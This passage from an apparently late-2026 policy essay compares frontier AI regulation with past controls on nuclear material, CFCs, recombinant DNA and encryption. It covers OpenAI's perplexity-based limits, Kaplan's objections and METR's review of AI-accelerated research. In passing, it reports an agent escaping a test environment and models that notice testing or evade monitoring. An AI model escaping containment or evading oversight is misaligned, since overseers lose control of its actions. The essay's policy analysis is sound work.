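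Traditional safety engineering also starts from the context in which a system will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Safety work on frontier models instead focuses on abilities that matter in almost any setting, such as evading human control.

A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction between phosgene, which industry may use in bulk, and sarin, which has little or no peaceful use. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for complete instructions for making sarin, so a developer can train its model to refuse everyone with little loss to legitimate users. Finding flaws in software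 is more like phosgene, because many people have legitimate reasons to do it.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company rather than its models or their uses. It argues that rules on use can burden development as much as rules on models do, because customers who face a lot of paperwork will buy less AI. Rules on models have to identify the dangerous ones, and training compute is becoming a less reliable way to do that. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

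Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it is unclear what counts as training compute. A law would have to specify whether to include failed training runs, or the compute a company uses to generate training data. It would also have to deal with the case where a model above the threshold discovers a better training method, and the company then uses that method to build a powerful model below the threshold.

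Their alternative is a law that applies to any company spending more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. American regulators already oversee banks and insurers as whole companies, because their products change too fast to regulate one at a time. Such a law could cover more than the models themselves, such as how a company protects its training methods from theft. The California and New York laws partly follow this approach, since their main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A law based on spending would not cover a small company that cheaply adapted someone else's powerful model.

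The three approaches differ most over harm that happens before release. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's computers while its developer is testing it:

| What the law regulates | Duties before the break-in | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Probably none, since no customer has used the model | The victim can sue the developer |
| Models | Safety checks before training or testing, if the model is above the threshold | The developer reports the incident and may face a penalty |
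| Companies | Rules on how the company runs its tests, whatever the model's size | The same |

Perault doesn't discuss accidents of this kind. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers assess the risks before training the most advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's dangerous tendencies would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context also supports regulating the company here, because a test with live internet access is riskier than the same test without it.

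On this condition, AI is closest to recombinant DNA in 1974, when nobody had yet written a rule on use that could fail. The NIH loosened its rules on that research within a few years. Unlike recombinant DNA in 1974, though, AI is already on sale to the public, so a failure of the ordinary laws would show much sooner.

### Open weights and the recall of a model

The June directive took two of Anthropic's models offline within hours because the company kept their weights on its own servers. No government could do this to a model with open weights, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep and share copies, and nobody can track those down the way the FDA tracked down bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937. Anyone with a copy can also train the safeguards out of it.

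Open weights therefore resemble the encryption program PGP, which also spread beyond the government's reach. The main difference is the hardware they need. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so just storing the model takes 20 of them. A company, a government or a well-funded criminal group can easily rent that many, but a teenager with a laptop can't. Smaller models need far less hardware.

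Encryption mainly protected the people who used it. Open-weight models also protect their users, for instance when a bank uses one to check its code without sending the code to an outside company. But they can also help people attack others.

Whether anyone can undo the harm depends on the misuse. If a model helps someone find a flaw in a program, the program's maker can fix the flaw but can't retrieve data that thieves have already copied. Anderljung and colleagues thought AI might eventually help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders find and fix flaws faster. A disease designed with a model's help would be much harder to contain, and in that respect a model with strong biological abilities is closer to gain-of-function research than to encryption.

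### Few developers and scarce chips

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, whose systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The EPA needed sales records from a similar number of companies to plan its limits on CFCs. Training also takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which come from one designer and one manufacturer.

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but a chokepoint based on chips is likely to weaken over time. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has changed little since 1945, whereas better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. If they halved it every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A Chinese company could train that model in about 16 months on the 760 or so H100s it can rent in one foreign data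 centre without triggering the November licensing rule.

Competitors can also save compute by distilling a stronger model. This is a little like making bomb material from reactor fuel, since in both cases someone else has already done much of the expensive work. Nuclear suppliers can refuse to sell fuel to a country they distrust, whereas an AI company can close suspicious accounts but has to keep answering questions from millions of customers to stay in business.

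The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best American ones. That gap could mean the chip controls are working, since it might be smaller without them, or that they are failing, since it is so short. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. A lead of some months is much shorter than the four years between the first American nuclear test and the first Soviet one. It would give software companies some time to repair flaws before everyone had a model that could find them, but it isn't long enough to pass most laws.

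Unlike a stolen bomb, which is dangerous by itself, a stolen model needs chips to run, and running thousands of copies takes a lot of them. Controls on chips can therefore limit how widely people use a powerful model even after its weights have spread.

### The proposal from OpenAI

Some of the people who build these systems have asked for limits on them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure where a limit might be set. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the broader case for limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

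The essay sets out two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and companies should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

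That is a fair reading of the essay alone, but Pachocki was more specific. His measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, called pretraining. The model gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

Loss = the average of −ln(p) over a test text

Perplexity = e raised to the power of the loss

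The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

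*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and better at noticing when they are being tested. So he wants companies to commit to a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

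### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with AECI, an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test scores into one number:

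| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan had made the same complaint about compute thresholds, using o1 as their example.

Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the score by changing how they train a model or how they format the test. And a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

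Comparing companies is also difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not the scores themselves. Davidmanheim adds that the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives the correct word a 1 in 16 chance. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 16. If it is two tokens, each with a 1 in 4 chance, the perplexity per token is only 4, although the model predicted the word equally well. Measuring per character would solve this, but the companies would still need a common test text that they all keep out of their training data.

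Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. This approach would be harder to game than a single score, but also harder to turn into a clear rule. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had an easier job because they could weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys.

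### What the companies stand to gain

Perault argues that rules on models favour big companies, which can afford dozens of lawyers while start-ups can't. Perault's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in the argument. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which supports such rules, had several contributors who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so that side has interests too.

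The objection that regulation protects leading companies from competition is weaker against a limit on the most capable models. Start-ups are far from such a limit, and the companies proposing it would reach it first, which would let their competitors catch up. OpenAI says that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and describes the competitive disadvantage as real. Leading companies might gain more from the details of the limit, because they would help write the tests and choose the milestones. A cap on pretraining, for example, would favor whichever company is best at reinforcement learning.

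Comparing these companies to Berg's group flatters them, because the group named two kinds of experiment and asked everyone to stop them at once. OpenAI's position is closer to DuPont's in September 1986, when DuPont endorsed a worldwide limit on CFCs without accepting an immediate cut. DuPont also wanted its European competitors under the same rules. But DuPont still denied any immediate hazard, while Pachocki and Kaplan both say the danger is a reason for limits. DuPont also hoped to sell substitutes at a higher price, whereas nobody has a safer product that could replace the most capable AI.

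### What leverage governments have

Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so no agency can control its development through funding as the NIH could with recombinant DNA research. The software companies that sold encryption in the 1990s also did not need government money.

The US government does control exports, and AI companies want to stay on good terms with it. This was enough to get two models taken offline in June and another held back for two weeks, although it is unclear whether export law covers access to a model. The government has little leverage over Chinese developers except through chips. The Montreal Protocol's members could threaten to stop buying refrigerators from countries that stayed out, but a similar threat wouldn't work on a Chinese company that gives its model weights away, because it has no sales to lose.

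The government could control AI models at the point of sale, as it does medicines, but those controls would not cover a model that a company keeps to itself and uses to build the next one.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Companies already use AI to help develop AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

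The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews between 12 August and 29 October, and took no payment.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The calculation behind this used AECI, the same index that Kaplan uses:

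| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain. By that estimate, if Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI accounts for roughly 0.8 of the extra year. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

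Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Keeping this from competitors is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR itself saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it, whereas the FDA could demand a company's test results under the 1962 drug law.

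One reason for doubt is that progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its own index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A similar change in method might explain part of the latest acceleration, but it can't be the same change, because METR's comparison starts in March 2024 and so already includes the faster pace.

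Measurement is another problem, because Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on some of the tests behind the index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and also conclude, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's best estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

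The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

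On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The company had set the threshold itself, and for the three months between its August report and the filing, outsiders could debate only a redacted document.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October it reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the unusually strong results of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and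 investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Google released new models between the two statements, so both could be true. Kavukcuoglu may also have used the term more loosely, to include AI that helps human researchers. Without an outside assessment like METR's, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

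Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's evidence doesn't establish this, because it covers one company and well-specified tasks. Further progress may depend on things AI is still bad at, such as deciding which questions are worth studying, but METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

None of the historical technologies helped to develop itself in this way. Enriched uranium didn't make physicists better at enrichment, and CFC factories didn't design new ones. Faster research also leaves legislators less time. The controls that have kept most of their force arrived 5 to 59 years after the first warning, and most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law. If the industry were progressing at twice its earlier pace, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used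 to make in three years.
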